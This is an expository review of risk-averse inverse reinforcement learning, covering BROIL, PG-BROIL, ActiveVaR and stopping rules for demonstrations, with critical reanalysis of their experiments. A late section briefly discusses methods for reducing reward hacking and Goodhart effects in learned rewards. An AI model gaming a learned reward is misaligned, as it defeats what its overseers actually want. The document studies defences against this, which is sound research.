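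Regan and Boutilier argue that maximizing the worst return makes an agent too cautious, because a reward function can give every policy a low return. Policy loss penalizes a policy only when another would have done better. On 20 small random MDPs, with a simulated user answering yes-or-no questions about individual rewards, policies chosen by policy loss were much closer to optimal than those chosen by worst return.

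They also prefer a worst-case limit to a Bayesian average. If the largest possible loss is 6.7, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than 6.7, whichever of the permitted rewards is true. In their view, a percentile of a posterior gives no such bound. The same criticism applies to CVaR, because it averages over the tail, and the result under an individual reward can be much worse than that average.

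Finding the smallest worst-case loss over a continuous set of rewards takes a lot of computation, because each reward has its own best policy. Regan and Boutilier's exact method was feasible only for small MDPs. A finite list of reward samples largely removes this difficulty, because the best return under each sample is then a fixed number. BROIL's program could subtract that number just as it subtracts the demonstrator's return.

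Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use reward samples, but they infer them from a reward function that a designer wrote instead of from behaviour. In their example, the designer had maps with dirt, grass and targets in mind and forgot that lava might exist. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted on those maps. Since the maps contained no lava, every weight on lava fits the evidence equally well. The robot draws a set of reward samples and plans for the worst of them, so it avoids the lava.

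In planning for the worst case, choosing the worst sampled reward function separately at each step of the route protected the robot better than choosing one for the whole route. A single sample for the whole route has to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain, and a limited set may not contain one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step version may be too pessimistic, because it can treat lava as terrible in one step and grass as terrible in the next, although no single sampled reward function rates both that low.

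Huang and colleagues maximize the worst return over all rewards under which the expert is nearly optimal, without using a probability distribution. In one test, the expert gave demonstrations on a 10-by-10 grid with four terrain types. The agent then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that also contained a fifth type, which it avoided completely. In another test, a cart balancing a pole had an unmarked block on each side. The first expert had shown only that the left block was worth avoiding, but the agent stayed away from both. After data from a second expert showed that the right block was harmless, the agent ranged further to the right.

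| Method | Rewards it considers | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | Every weighted average of known components | Margin over the expert |
| Regan and Boutilier | Every reward within the user's stated limits | Loss against the best policy |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A set of posterior samples, all treated alike | Return relative to a reference point |
| Huang and colleagues | Every reward under which the expert is nearly optimal | Return |
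| Brown and colleagues | Posterior samples, weighted by probability | Return or baseline regret |

These guarantees make an agent too cautious. An agent that has never seen red terrain avoids it because red might be lava, and it would avoid what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold" for the same reason. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. The worst case over posterior samples also gets worse the longer the sampler runs, because each new sample can lower the minimum but never raise it, whereas CVaR at a fixed $\alpha$ converges. BROIL approaches the worst-case answer as $\lambda$ falls to 0 and $\alpha$ rises, because CVaR equals the return under the worst sample once the tail is no larger than a single sample.

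### A factory and an unfamiliar corner of a grid

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small problems. In the first, a factory has to decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. The problem has four states, one for each stage of wear, and two actions, replacing the parts or doing nothing. There are no demonstrations, so the uncertainty about costs comes from a prior. Under this prior, doing nothing usually costs little but can cost a great deal, and the tail of the cost distribution gets longer as the machine ages. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution.

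The researchers drew 2,000 reward samples and solved the program for several values of $\lambda$ at $\alpha = 0.99$, so the tail consisted of the worst 20 samples. At $\lambda = 1$ the policy never replaced anything, since doing nothing is cheaper on average. At $\lambda = 0$ it always replaced parts in the oldest state and chose randomly whether to replace them in the two states before it. Intermediate values greatly improved CVaR while only slightly reducing average return. The example illustrates the effect of $\lambda$ convincingly, although the problem was designed with the kind of long tail that makes caution worthwhile.

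The second problem is the grid of red and white cells that the route example comes from. The agent has to act in a corner that its single demonstration never reached. The researchers drew 2,000 samples from the posterior with $\beta = 10$ and set $\alpha$ to 0.95.

The two versions of BROIL differed as they do in the rescaled route example. With baseline regret and $\lambda = 0$, the agent avoided red cells completely, and as $\lambda$ rose it became willing to take a shortcut. With expected return and $\lambda = 0$, it cut through a red cell, because under some of the worst reward functions white cells had a large penalty and red cells only a slightly larger one. A designer who set $\lambda$ to 0 to keep the agent off unfamiliar ground would therefore have failed with the expected-return version.

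That version also chose a different action from the demonstrator in one state the demonstrator had visited. A reviewer suspected that the agent was indifferent between two actions there. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to their model of the human, which allows for occasional mistakes at $\beta = 10$. With a much larger $\beta$, the agent matched every demonstrated action.

BROIL had a better average and CVaR than both maximum entropy and a version of Syed's method. The other two methods produced erratic policies. Maximum entropy sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. Syed's method avoided red cells but put so much weight on reproducing the demonstrator's feature totals that it did not always finish quickly.

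This comparison favors BROIL because BROIL maximizes a combination of the two scores used to judge the policies. Brown and colleagues scored all the policies over the posterior to avoid committing to one true reward, and a reviewer praised this choice as fair. But if the evaluation uses the same samples as BROIL's optimization, no other policy can beat any of BROIL's solutions on both scores. The experiment therefore measures how much the other methods lose on those scores by pursuing a different goal. It does not test whether BROIL's policies are better for a person whose real reward is known, and scores on the samples used to choose a policy tend to overstate its performance.

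Brown and colleagues also ran Syed's method without its main advantage, the assumption that the agent knows which features are good and which are bad. The adversary could then reward or punish any feature, so the guaranteed margin becomes the negative of the feature-count bound, $-\max_j |\Delta_j|$. This is never positive, so the best the agent can do is match the demonstrator exactly. The change suits a test in which the agent starts without this knowledge, and Syed and colleagues describe the same adjustment. An agent that knew both colours lower the reward could instead have looked for a route with fewer white cells and no extra red ones.

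### How large a task it can handle

Solving the program for a 60-by-60 grid, which has 3,600 states, took an average of 119.34 seconds on a laptop with SciPy, a scientific software library. Brown and colleagues contrast this with two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a grid of similar size. That method solves a different and harder problem, in which the reward is known but the environment is random, so the comparison is weak evidence of either algorithm's quality. The 119 seconds don't include the time needed to produce the reward samples.

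The program has one variable for each state-action pair, one for each reward sample, and one for $\sigma$. With four actions, the large grid has 14,400 occupancy variables. Syed and colleagues quote a worst-case solving time that grows as the 3.5th power of the program's size. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the worst-case time by about 11, though solvers are usually much faster. A task with continuous states or camera images has no finite table of occupancies to solve for, so Javed and colleagues instead improve a policy by taking gradient steps on the same objective.

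All four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Brown and colleagues supported accepting it, but three asked for larger or more realistic tests. One reviewer suggested avoiding the computation needed for sampling by writing the distribution over rewards by hand and using BROIL only as a planner.

The version that protects the return does not require rewards to be linear in the available features, which addresses one reviewer's worry that real rewards seldom are. The program is linear because the return is linear in the occupancies, and this holds for any reward function that assigns a number to each state and action, including a deep network. Linear features matter only for the speed of the sampler and for estimating the demonstrator's baseline from a few runs.

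Two reviewers asked what happens if the prior or posterior is wrong, and another asked how MCMC sampling errors affect the chosen policy. The experiments address neither question. Brown and colleagues note that BROIL accepts a posterior from any source, including methods designed to withstand bad priors or demonstrations, but this leaves the problem to whoever supplies the posterior. They state that BROIL does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match people's expectations of safe behaviour.

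One reviewer was also not convinced that CVaR is the best way to express caution. The framework does not depend on CVaR. Entropic risk, which penalizes low outcomes exponentially instead of cutting off a tail, would turn the linear program into a convex one that is still tractable. It replaces $\alpha$ with another parameter that someone must set.

### Who sets lambda and alpha

Brown and colleagues leave the user to choose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ according to how much risk the application can tolerate. They suggest values of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1 where risk matters, but offer no rule for $\lambda$. Data about the task can't supply one, because the demonstrations are evidence of what the person wants, not of how cautious a machine should be while it is unsure. The user may also not be the person harmed in the bad cases. For example, the owner of a self-driving car gains from a faster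 journey, while much of the risk falls on pedestrians.

A value of $\lambda$ can be interpreted only alongside the other choices. In the route example, the shortcut becomes acceptable at 0.91 when a white cell costs 1, and at 0.29 when the weight vectors have length 1 and the agent protects its margin over the demonstrator. If the agent protects its return instead, the shortcut is acceptable at any $\lambda$. A regulator who required "$\lambda$ of at most 0.5" would forbid the shortcut under the first convention and permit it under the other two.

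It is easier to choose among policies than to choose $\lambda$. Solving the program for a range of $\lambda$ gives a list of policies, each with its average and its CVaR. On small problems the list is short because the best policy changes only at a few thresholds. In the route example, the list has two entries, the shortcut and the detour. Someone who knows the floor and would have to clean up after the robot can choose between them.

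## Can the same balance be learned by trial and error in continuous control?

BROIL's linear program needs a finite table of states and the transition probabilities between them. Neither is available for a robot arm, because its joint angles vary continuously and nobody knows exactly how it will respond to each torque. Policy gradient methods don't require them. They start with a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network, run it, and then shift the parameters so that actions that turned out well become more likely. Javed and colleagues derive such an update for BROIL's objective and call the algorithm PG-BROIL.

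### One batch of runs, scored under every reward

PG-BROIL takes a list of reward samples $r_1, \dots, r_N$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ and repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of runs.
2. Score every run under every reward sample. The average score under $r_i$ estimates the policy's expected return $v_i$.
3. Find the threshold $\sigma^*$ that maximizes Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR.
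4. Change $\theta$ by a gradient step that gives extra weight to the reward samples with $v_i \le \sigma^*$.

The third step takes little computation. The formula is piecewise linear in $\sigma$ and its slope changes only at the values $v_i$, so the algorithm tries each of them and keeps the best. Scoring the runs under 20 rewards instead of one takes more computation but no extra runs, and collecting runs is usually the most demanding part.

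An ordinary policy gradient multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely, by a measure of how good the action was. The usual measure is the advantage, which compares the action with the policy's average behaviour in that state. PG-BROIL computes an advantage $\Phi^i_t$ under each reward sample and combines them into one weight:

$$w_t = \sum_{i=1}^N p_i\,\Phi^i_t\left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le \sigma^*]\right).$$

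The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\lambda = 1$ the bracket is always 1, and $w_t$ is the advantage under the posterior's mean reward. At $\lambda = 0$ only reward samples in the tail contribute to the update, so it favours actions that look good under the rewards on which the policy currently does badly. Once the policy improves on those, other reward samples enter the tail and determine the update. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ keeps the update from shrinking as the tail gets smaller.

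Since only the advantage changes, the weight fits into any policy gradient algorithm. Javed and colleagues use REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, for one task. For the others, they use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. They also derive a version for baseline regret. The demonstrator's return does not depend on $\theta$, so subtracting it affects only which samples fall in the tail.

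The linear program finds the best policy exactly. A gradient method may not, because BROIL's objective is concave in the state-action occupancies but generally not in a network's parameters. In *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) study a similar gradient method for finite MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities. They prove that their basic algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the parameters helps. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/2} + r^{-1/2}$, where $T$ is the number of updates and $r$ is the number of samples behind each gradient estimate.

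### Too much weight on the threshold sample

The weight formula is inaccurate when the posterior is a short list of samples. The threshold $\sigma^*$ always equals one of the $v_i$, and the indicator gives the corresponding sample its full weight even if only part of its probability lies in the tail.

The paper's first test shows how large the error is. It uses seven equally likely reward functions, and the appendix gives $\alpha = 0.95$. The tail has probability 0.05, less than any single reward function's 1/7, so CVaR is the return under the worst of the seven. That return's gradient should have a weight of 1, but the formula gives it $(1/7)/0.05$, or about 2.9.

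Wang and colleagues state that the weights any coherent risk measure places on the posterior must average to 1, a condition the formula violates. Their own expression for CVaR contains the same indicator, which is harmless for the continuous distributions they have in mind. Their procedure for a general risk measure works with samples and imposes the condition explicitly. A simple correction for PG-BROIL is to count only the part of the threshold sample's probability needed to bring the tail up to $1-\alpha$.

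If the tail lies within one sample, the error amounts to a different trade-off weight. Let $k$ be the total weight that the formula gives the tail, which should be 1. The update then points in the direction that would be correct for

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)k}.$$

With $k = 2.9$, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 has the effect of setting it to 0.26. In the test, a cart balances a pole on a track and receives a reward of $b$ times its position at each step, where $b$ is one of $-1, -0.8, \dots, 0.2$. A cart one unit left of centre earns 0.4 per step on average over the seven values and −0.2 in the worst case. Ignoring the risk of dropping the pole, the objective favours the left side whenever $\lambda$ is above 1/3. With the printed weights, the cart goes left only when $\lambda$ is above 0.59. A designer who chose 0.5 would therefore get a cart that stays in the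 middle, assuming the code follows the paper. Every setting still produces a policy that is right for some $\lambda$, so the error affects the $\lambda$ labels on the trade-off curve but not the curve itself.

Relabelling does not help when the tail covers several samples. For the shortcut at $\alpha = 0.80$, the worst fifth of the posterior is split equally between the hypothesis that red carries a penalty of 20 and the hypothesis that it carries a penalty of 3. Each should have a weight of 0.5, but the formula gives 0.5 to the first and 1.5 to the second, so the milder hypothesis gets most of the weight in the update.

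The error becomes negligible with many samples. For 2,000 samples at $\alpha = 0.99$, it adds at most 5 per cent to the weight of the tail unless several returns tie. But Javed and colleagues keep only 20 posterior samples in their tests with demonstrations. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the tail then contains exactly one sample, so the lowest and second-lowest returns are equally good choices for $\sigma^*$, and rounding determines whether one reward function or two receive a weight of 1. Even with the right weights, the tail is a single reward function, and a VaR bound at that level would need 59 samples.

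### Tests with a hand-written reward distribution

In three tests, the researchers skipped reward inference and gave the agent a distribution they had chosen themselves. In the cart task, lower values of $\lambda$ gave a better CVaR and a lower average return, as expected.

The second task is pointmass navigation, in which a small robot pushes itself towards a goal across a plane with gray patches. At every step it incurs a penalty equal to its squared distance from the goal, and for each step in gray it receives an uncertain reward $b$. The value of $b$ is −500 or −40 with probability 0.05 each, 0 with probability 0.2, 40 with probability 0.3, and 50 with probability 0.4. The printed formula subtracts $b$, which would make −500 a bonus, but $b$ has to be a reward because Javed and colleagues say that its mean of 5 makes crossing favourable on average. At $\alpha = 0.96$, the tail for a robot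 that crosses gray consists entirely of the −500 case. With a high $\lambda$ the robot drove straight through, at 0.45 it partly avoided the gray, and with a low $\lambda$ it took a longer path almost entirely outside.

Training became unstable at $\lambda = 0$. The resulting policy did worse than the $\lambda = 0.2$ policy on both average return and CVaR, even though CVaR was the only quantity it was trained to maximize. Javed and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from the indicator, which abruptly switches reward samples in and out of the tail.

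The faulty weights are another possible cause. If a batch contains a crossing, the −500 case receives a total weight of $0.05/0.04 = 1.25$. If no run in the batch touches gray, the returns under all five hypotheses are equal and the indicator is 1 for each, so the tail's total weight is $1/0.04 = 25$. Near $\lambda = 0$, the raw size of the update can therefore change about twentyfold from one batch to the next. PPO's limits on each update would reduce some of that variation.

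Neither explanation fits the researchers' next experiment very well. They replaced CVaR with entropic risk, which multiplies each sample's share of the update by

$$\frac{e^{-\kappa v_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{-\kappa v_j}},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. These weights change smoothly and always average to 1, yet the results were similar. Entropic risk also brings back the problem of units, because $\kappa$ has to suit the size of the returns. Javed and colleagues used 0.001 for the cart and 1 for a later task.

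Methods that apply CVaR to individual runs have a related problem because they learn only from the worst runs. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) repeats the criticism that this makes them prone to "blindness to success". PG-BROIL keeps every run and discards only the reward samples outside the tail, so a successful run still contributes if it scores well under a reward in the tail.

In the third task, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target on a table with a red circle. Being inside the circle adds +2 to the reward with probability 0.8, −2 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The arm entered the circle in fewer episodes as $\lambda$ fell.

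Javed and colleagues also found that $\lambda$ had little or no effect when $\alpha$ was 0.8 or lower. They do not name the tasks, and the objective does not explain the result. In pointmass navigation, the worst fifth of the distribution averages −135 per step in gray, against +5 for the whole distribution. The two terms of the objective differ sharply at that level, so one would expect $\lambda$ to matter.

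These tests show that $\lambda$ roughly controls how cautious the policy is when the distribution over rewards is correct by construction. They don't cover the harder case, where the distribution is inferred from a person's behaviour.

### Learning from a handful of ranked runs

The remaining tests use reward samples from Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior from preferences between recorded runs. In TrashBot, a robot with the same controls as the pointmass must pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the gray border. One of the researchers steered the robot by hand to produce the demonstrations, and the learner received three comparisons between them. The reward's three features were being in the white area, being in the gray area, and picking up trash.

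In the second task, the reaching arm learned from five comparisons between runs in which the red circle was never near the target and the arm never entered the circle. The researchers then trained and tested the policies with random target positions, so the circle was sometimes in the way.

Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a classifier cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and RAIL is a version of GAIL that avoids unlucky runs. These three methods received only the better run of each pair. Two other methods learned a reward from the comparisons. One optimized the best-fitting reward, and the other optimized the mean of the posterior.

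| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in gray | Arm: steps in red circle | Arm: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The most informative comparison is between PG-BROIL and optimizing the mean reward, because both use the same kind of posterior and differ only in that the mean-reward method ignores the tail. In TrashBot, PG-BROIL collected five times as much trash as the mean-reward method. Javed and colleagues explain that white ground had about the same value as trash under the mean reward, so the robot had little incentive to do more than stay on white. Some of the reward samples gave white ground a negative weight. A robot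 that idles on white does badly under those samples, so PG-BROIL had to go after the trash.

But the trash lies in the white area, so a robot that collects it loses almost nothing on the white feature. The best policy for the mean reward would therefore also collect trash. The policy trained on the mean reward scored 1.6 pieces, so training failed to find the best one, and at least part of PG-BROIL's advantage comes from a reward signal that is easier to learn from. An easier signal is useful, but that is a different benefit from protecting a person against a wrong guess about what they want.

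The figure for time in gray is also less reliable than it looks. PG-BROIL averages 0.1 steps in gray over ten training runs in the main results, but 2.0 in a second table in the appendix, which is more than either of the other reward-learning methods. It leads in trash collected in both tables, with 9.2 pieces in the second, and it kept that lead in a test where GAIL received 82 times as many training steps and still collected only 3.3 pieces.

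The arm is a better test of caution. All the reward samples assigned a high reward to the target, while the weight on the red circle ranged from −1 to 1 because no demonstration had touched the circle. The mean weight happened to be positive, so the agent that optimized the mean reward went through the circle. PG-BROIL mostly went around it and still spent slightly more time at the target than that agent did. GAIL and RAIL also stayed out of the circle, but they hardly ever reached the target.

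A positive mean is odd, though, because when the demonstrations contain no evidence about a feature, positive and negative weights of equal size fit them equally well, so the average should be close to zero. With 20 samples, the average can easily be positive or negative by chance. Some of the mean-reward agent's confidence about the circle may therefore be due to chance, and more samples would have removed it.

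The last task is the Atari game Boxing, in which the score is hits landed minus hits taken. The learner saw three comparisons between runs of a barely trained agent. PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, and the next best method scored 1.7. The mean and best-fitting rewards weighted landing hits heavily but did not account for the danger of staying close to the opponent.

All three tasks depend heavily on features that the researchers chose. In Boxing, the three features were landing a hit, taking a hit and keeping away, and the first two make up the score. In the arm task, one feature marks exactly the circle that the designers considered doubtful. Without that feature, the reward samples could not have represented any uncertainty about the circle, and PG-BROIL would have had nothing to hedge against. Javed and colleagues leave learning from raw images to future work.

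The arm and Boxing results each average only three training runs, and in Boxing PG-BROIL's standard deviation of 13.5 is more than half its mean. The researchers report the best value of $\lambda$ for TrashBot (0.8) and Boxing (0.3), and use 0.15 for the arm. They could find the best value because they knew the true goal. Someone with a real robot and an unknown reward couldn't choose $\lambda$ this way, and because the value differed in all three tasks, these results give little guidance for choosing it in a new one.

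### Later work on caution in control

Several later methods keep PG-BROIL's general plan but change what they sample. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) samples possible environments instead of possible rewards. A learned critic estimates the value of an action in each sampled environment, and training raises the policy's average value over the worst of them. A similar critic could take sampled rewards as input instead. *RACER* (2024) applies CVaR to a robot learning to drive fast, a setting where missing data makes crashes hard to predict.

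In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes use tree search rather than policy gradients to optimize the CVaR of the total return when the environment is uncertain. Their policy guards against both a wrong model and bad luck, so it would account for a bridge that collapses one time in a hundred, which PG-BROIL's risk term misses.

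Two other papers treat rewards as uncertain. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) samples both rewards and transitions from a posterior. To produce cautious behaviour, it maximizes the average value minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This method applies to continuous tasks and needs no threshold, but it also penalizes a policy for having unusually high value under some rewards. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) combines average return with VaR instead of CVaR and allows for errors in the distribution over rewards, which BROIL assumes is correct.

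*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines a cautious planner with questions to a person. The planner samples reward functions and looks for a route whose rewards are as certain as possible, while the person's answers gradually narrow the distribution of reward functions. A robot using this method could avoid a new type of terrain for a while and then learn that it is harmless.

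Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of a reward wherever value estimates or human annotators disagree about it. The paper reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds and simulated robots. However, the experiments used three simulated annotators, and the method assumes that large errors in the reward come with large disagreement.

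Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested that assumption with human labels in *Goodhart in the Planner* and found that it often failed. Their planner generates 256 variations on the actions of a policy cloned from demonstrations, scores them with a learned reward, and acts on an average weighted towards the highest-scoring variations. The cautious version trains five reward networks on the same labels and uses their mean minus their standard deviation as the score. The table gives the true return when the planner optimises the score aggressively.

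| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no planning | One learned reward | Cautious combination of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, crowd labels | 412 | 262 | 295 |
| Hopping robot, crowd labels | 502 | 356 | 374 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 504 | 801 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 216 | 261 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 436 | 406 |

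Caution helped a lot in one case, the drawer task with simulated labels, where the arm succeeded in all ten runs. With human labels, it succeeded in one of ten. In every row, the robot would have done better by following the cloned policy and ignoring the learned reward. The disagreement among the five networks understated the true spread of their errors by up to a factor of 2.8, because networks trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes.

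The comparison doesn't refute PG-BROIL, because five networks that differ only in their random starting point are a crude substitute for a reward posterior, and a penalty on standard deviation is not CVaR. But PG-BROIL's samples all come from one set of preferences and one list of features, so they can also share mistakes.

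## Can the bound tell a learner which demonstrations it needs and when to stop?

Adding two rankings put the Breakout bounds in the right order, but the researchers already knew which runs the bounds had misjudged. Someone teaching a robot at home doesn't have that knowledge and may give ten demonstrations of something the robot has already learned. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum have the robot compute the VaR of its policy loss from each possible starting state and ask for help where the VaR is highest. The robot stops asking once the highest VaR falls below a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

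### One question at a time

The method, ActiveVaR, computes the policy loss separately for each starting state. The robot repeats four steps.

1. Draw reward samples from the posterior, given the demonstrations so far.
2. Take the most probable reward function and compute its optimal policy.
3. For each candidate state, compute this policy's loss under every sample, and from these losses the VaR.
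4. Ask the person what to do in the state with the highest VaR, and add the answer to the demonstrations.

In the route example, let $\alpha = 0.95$, $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, and let the penalty for a white cell be 1. The most probable penalty for red is also 1, so the agent plans to take the shortcut. At the fork, this plan loses 15 with probability 0.1, so the VaR is 15 and the agent asks there. If the person takes the shortcut, the probability that the penalty for red is 20 falls almost to 0, the VaR drops to 0 and the agent stops.

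If the person takes the detour, 20 becomes the most probable penalty and the agent switches to the detour. The VaR is then 4, because there is still a 7 per cent probability that the penalty for red is only 1, in which case the detour is worse by 4. A second detour raises the probability of 20 to 0.96, and the agent stops asking. This works only if the agent counts both demonstrations. Brown and Niekum deleted repeated state-action pairs in their earlier experiments, and an agent that did so here would ask the same question forever.

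The robot can also ask for a critique. It shows a run of its current policy from the riskiest state, and the person marks the good and bad segments. That suits people who can recognize good behaviour but can't easily produce it.

The stopping rule is weaker than it looks because each state has its own worst 5 per cent of the posterior. Every state's VaR can be below $\varepsilon$ even when most reward samples have some state from which the policy does badly. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent among the states. On an 8-by-8 grid, this means setting $\alpha$ to about 0.9992 for each state, and a bound at that level needs more than 3,800 independent reward samples.

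### Uncertainty that does not matter

Older methods request demonstrations where they are most uncertain, regardless of what the robot would do there. Active Sampling, from 2009, computes how likely the person is to take each action under each reward sample, and picks the state where these probabilities vary most across the samples, as measured by entropy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states. In the first, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. In the second, each action is worth 2 or 3, and the better one is unknown. The entropy is 1.0 in the first state and 0.86 in the second, so Active Sampling picks the first, even though no demonstration there could change the robot's choice. The robot's loss in the first state is zero under every reward sample, so at $\alpha = 0.95$ ActiveVaR picks the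 second.

A later criterion uses the entropy of the person's predicted action, which can stay high however much the robot learns. In a state where all actions have the same effect, a noisily rational person chooses at random. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that querying such a state may add nothing. In one test, the grid contained a "jail" cell with no way out, and the method queried that cell every time and learned nothing useful.

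ActiveVaR can also query the wrong state. Suppose a first choice is worth +2 or −2 and always leads to a second choice worth +10 or −10, and the agent has no idea which action is better in either state. An agent that picks at random has an expected loss of 10 starting from the second state and $2 + 10\gamma$ starting from the first. If $\gamma$ is above 0.8, ActiveVaR queries the first state, although most of the loss comes from the second choice. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both states equally likely as starting points, the expected loss is 10.5. Learning the better action in the first state lowers it to 9.5, while learning the better action in the second lowers it to 1. Demonstrating a whole run instead of one action avoids this problem, because a run from the first state also passes through the second.

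The PAC paper's own method, PAC-EIG, avoids this by considering only the loss due to the next action. It queries the state where the answer should give the most information about whether the policy's action is right, nearly right or wrong. In 16 random 10-by-10 grids with two possible starting cells, a version that gives more weight to states the policy often visits reached zero loss within 50 answers, and ActiveVaR did worse. In 8-by-8 grids where runs could start anywhere, ActiveVaR did about as well as that version.

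PAC-EIG also has a theorem that gives an upper limit on the expected number of questions needed before the posterior meets a stated standard. The limit is extremely loose. For the 10-by-10 grids, with a tolerance of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.1 and an assumed discount factor of 0.9, it is about 1.5 trillion questions.

### From grids to a dinner table

Brown, Cui and Niekum tested ActiveVaR on 8-by-8 grids with 48 features. When the robot asked for single actions, its policy loss fell faster with ActiveVaR than with Active Sampling or random questions. When it asked for critiques of eight-step runs, it learned more from each question with a method based on information gain, but that method took 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. These times probably exclude sampling a new posterior, because random selection also requires that step and took only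 0.0015 seconds.

The advantage over random questions was small on these grids because almost any state was informative. On a grid with a barrier and few informative states, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

In a table-setting task, a robot had to learn where a person wanted a flower vase or a spoon. It generated 50 arrangements of the other objects and asked about the one where its own placement had the highest 0.95-VaR. Over 100 trials with simulated preferences, these questions led to smaller placement errors than random ones, and the bound stayed above the actual worst error. The loss is the distance between where the robot and the person would put the object, so a user can set the tolerance in centimetres.

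The more recent *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests ActiveVaR on a larger task, a simulated spacecraft landing called Lunar Lander, where each question asks for ten steps of demonstration. Over ten runs, ActiveVaR and an information-gain method both clearly outperformed choosing questions at random.

### When has the robot seen enough?

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) focuses on when to stop. A person gives demonstrations one at a time. After each, the robot recomputes its policy and the bound on the policy's VaR, and it announces that it has seen enough once the bound meets a threshold.

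A threshold in raw reward units would mean little to a user, so they divide the policy loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{normalized loss} = \frac{L(\pi, R)}{L(\pi_{\text{random}}, R)}.$$

A value of 0 means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. This improves on the ActiveVaR paper's suggestion to divide by the best achievable return, which can be negative. If the penalty for red is 20, the shortcut's loss of 15 divided by the best return of −8 is about −1.9, which is below any positive tolerance.

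Normalizing by the random policy has a drawback too, because the normalized loss doesn't show how much reward a mistake loses. At the fork, an agent that chooses at random takes the wrong route half the time, so a policy that always takes the wrong route has a normalized loss of 2, whether the mistake loses 2 or 15 units of reward.

The second criterion is for users who already have a working policy. The robot stops when it is confident that its new policy improves on this baseline by a chosen percentage, which Trinh and her co-authors define as the gain in return divided by the baseline's return. Here too, negative returns cause trouble, and the criterion makes sense only if the baseline's return is positive. If the baseline takes the detour and the penalty for red is 20, switching to the shortcut lowers the return from −8 to −23, but the formula counts this as an improvement of 188 per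 cent.

Trinh and colleagues tested normalized-loss thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 at $\alpha = 0.95$ in four tasks: a grid world, driving, Lunar Lander and steering around lava. The simulated demonstrator always acted optimally. They compared the bound with two simpler stopping rules. Under the convergence rule, the robot stops when several demonstrations in a row leave its policy unchanged, and under the held-out rule, it stops when its policy reproduces demonstrations it had set aside.

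The stopping decisions were scored by F1, which falls when the robot stops too early or fails to stop when its policy is good enough. An F1 of 0.99 allows at most about two early stops for every 100 correct ones. In the grid and driving tasks, the bound's F1 was near 1.00 at every threshold, and the robot needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations with the bound than with the held-out rule. The convergence rule required fewer demonstrations in these two tasks but made many more errors. When the robot chose the states itself, as in ActiveVaR, it needed about 13 per cent fewer demonstrations than with random states.

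They also replaced some of the optimal demonstrations with poor ones. The rate of early stops stayed below 5 per cent until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and then rose further.

Eleven people then taught the robot through an online interface without knowing which rule was in use. They rated the final policy from 1 to 5.

| | VaR bound | Convergence | Held-out demonstrations |
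|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Grid: rating | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: rating | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

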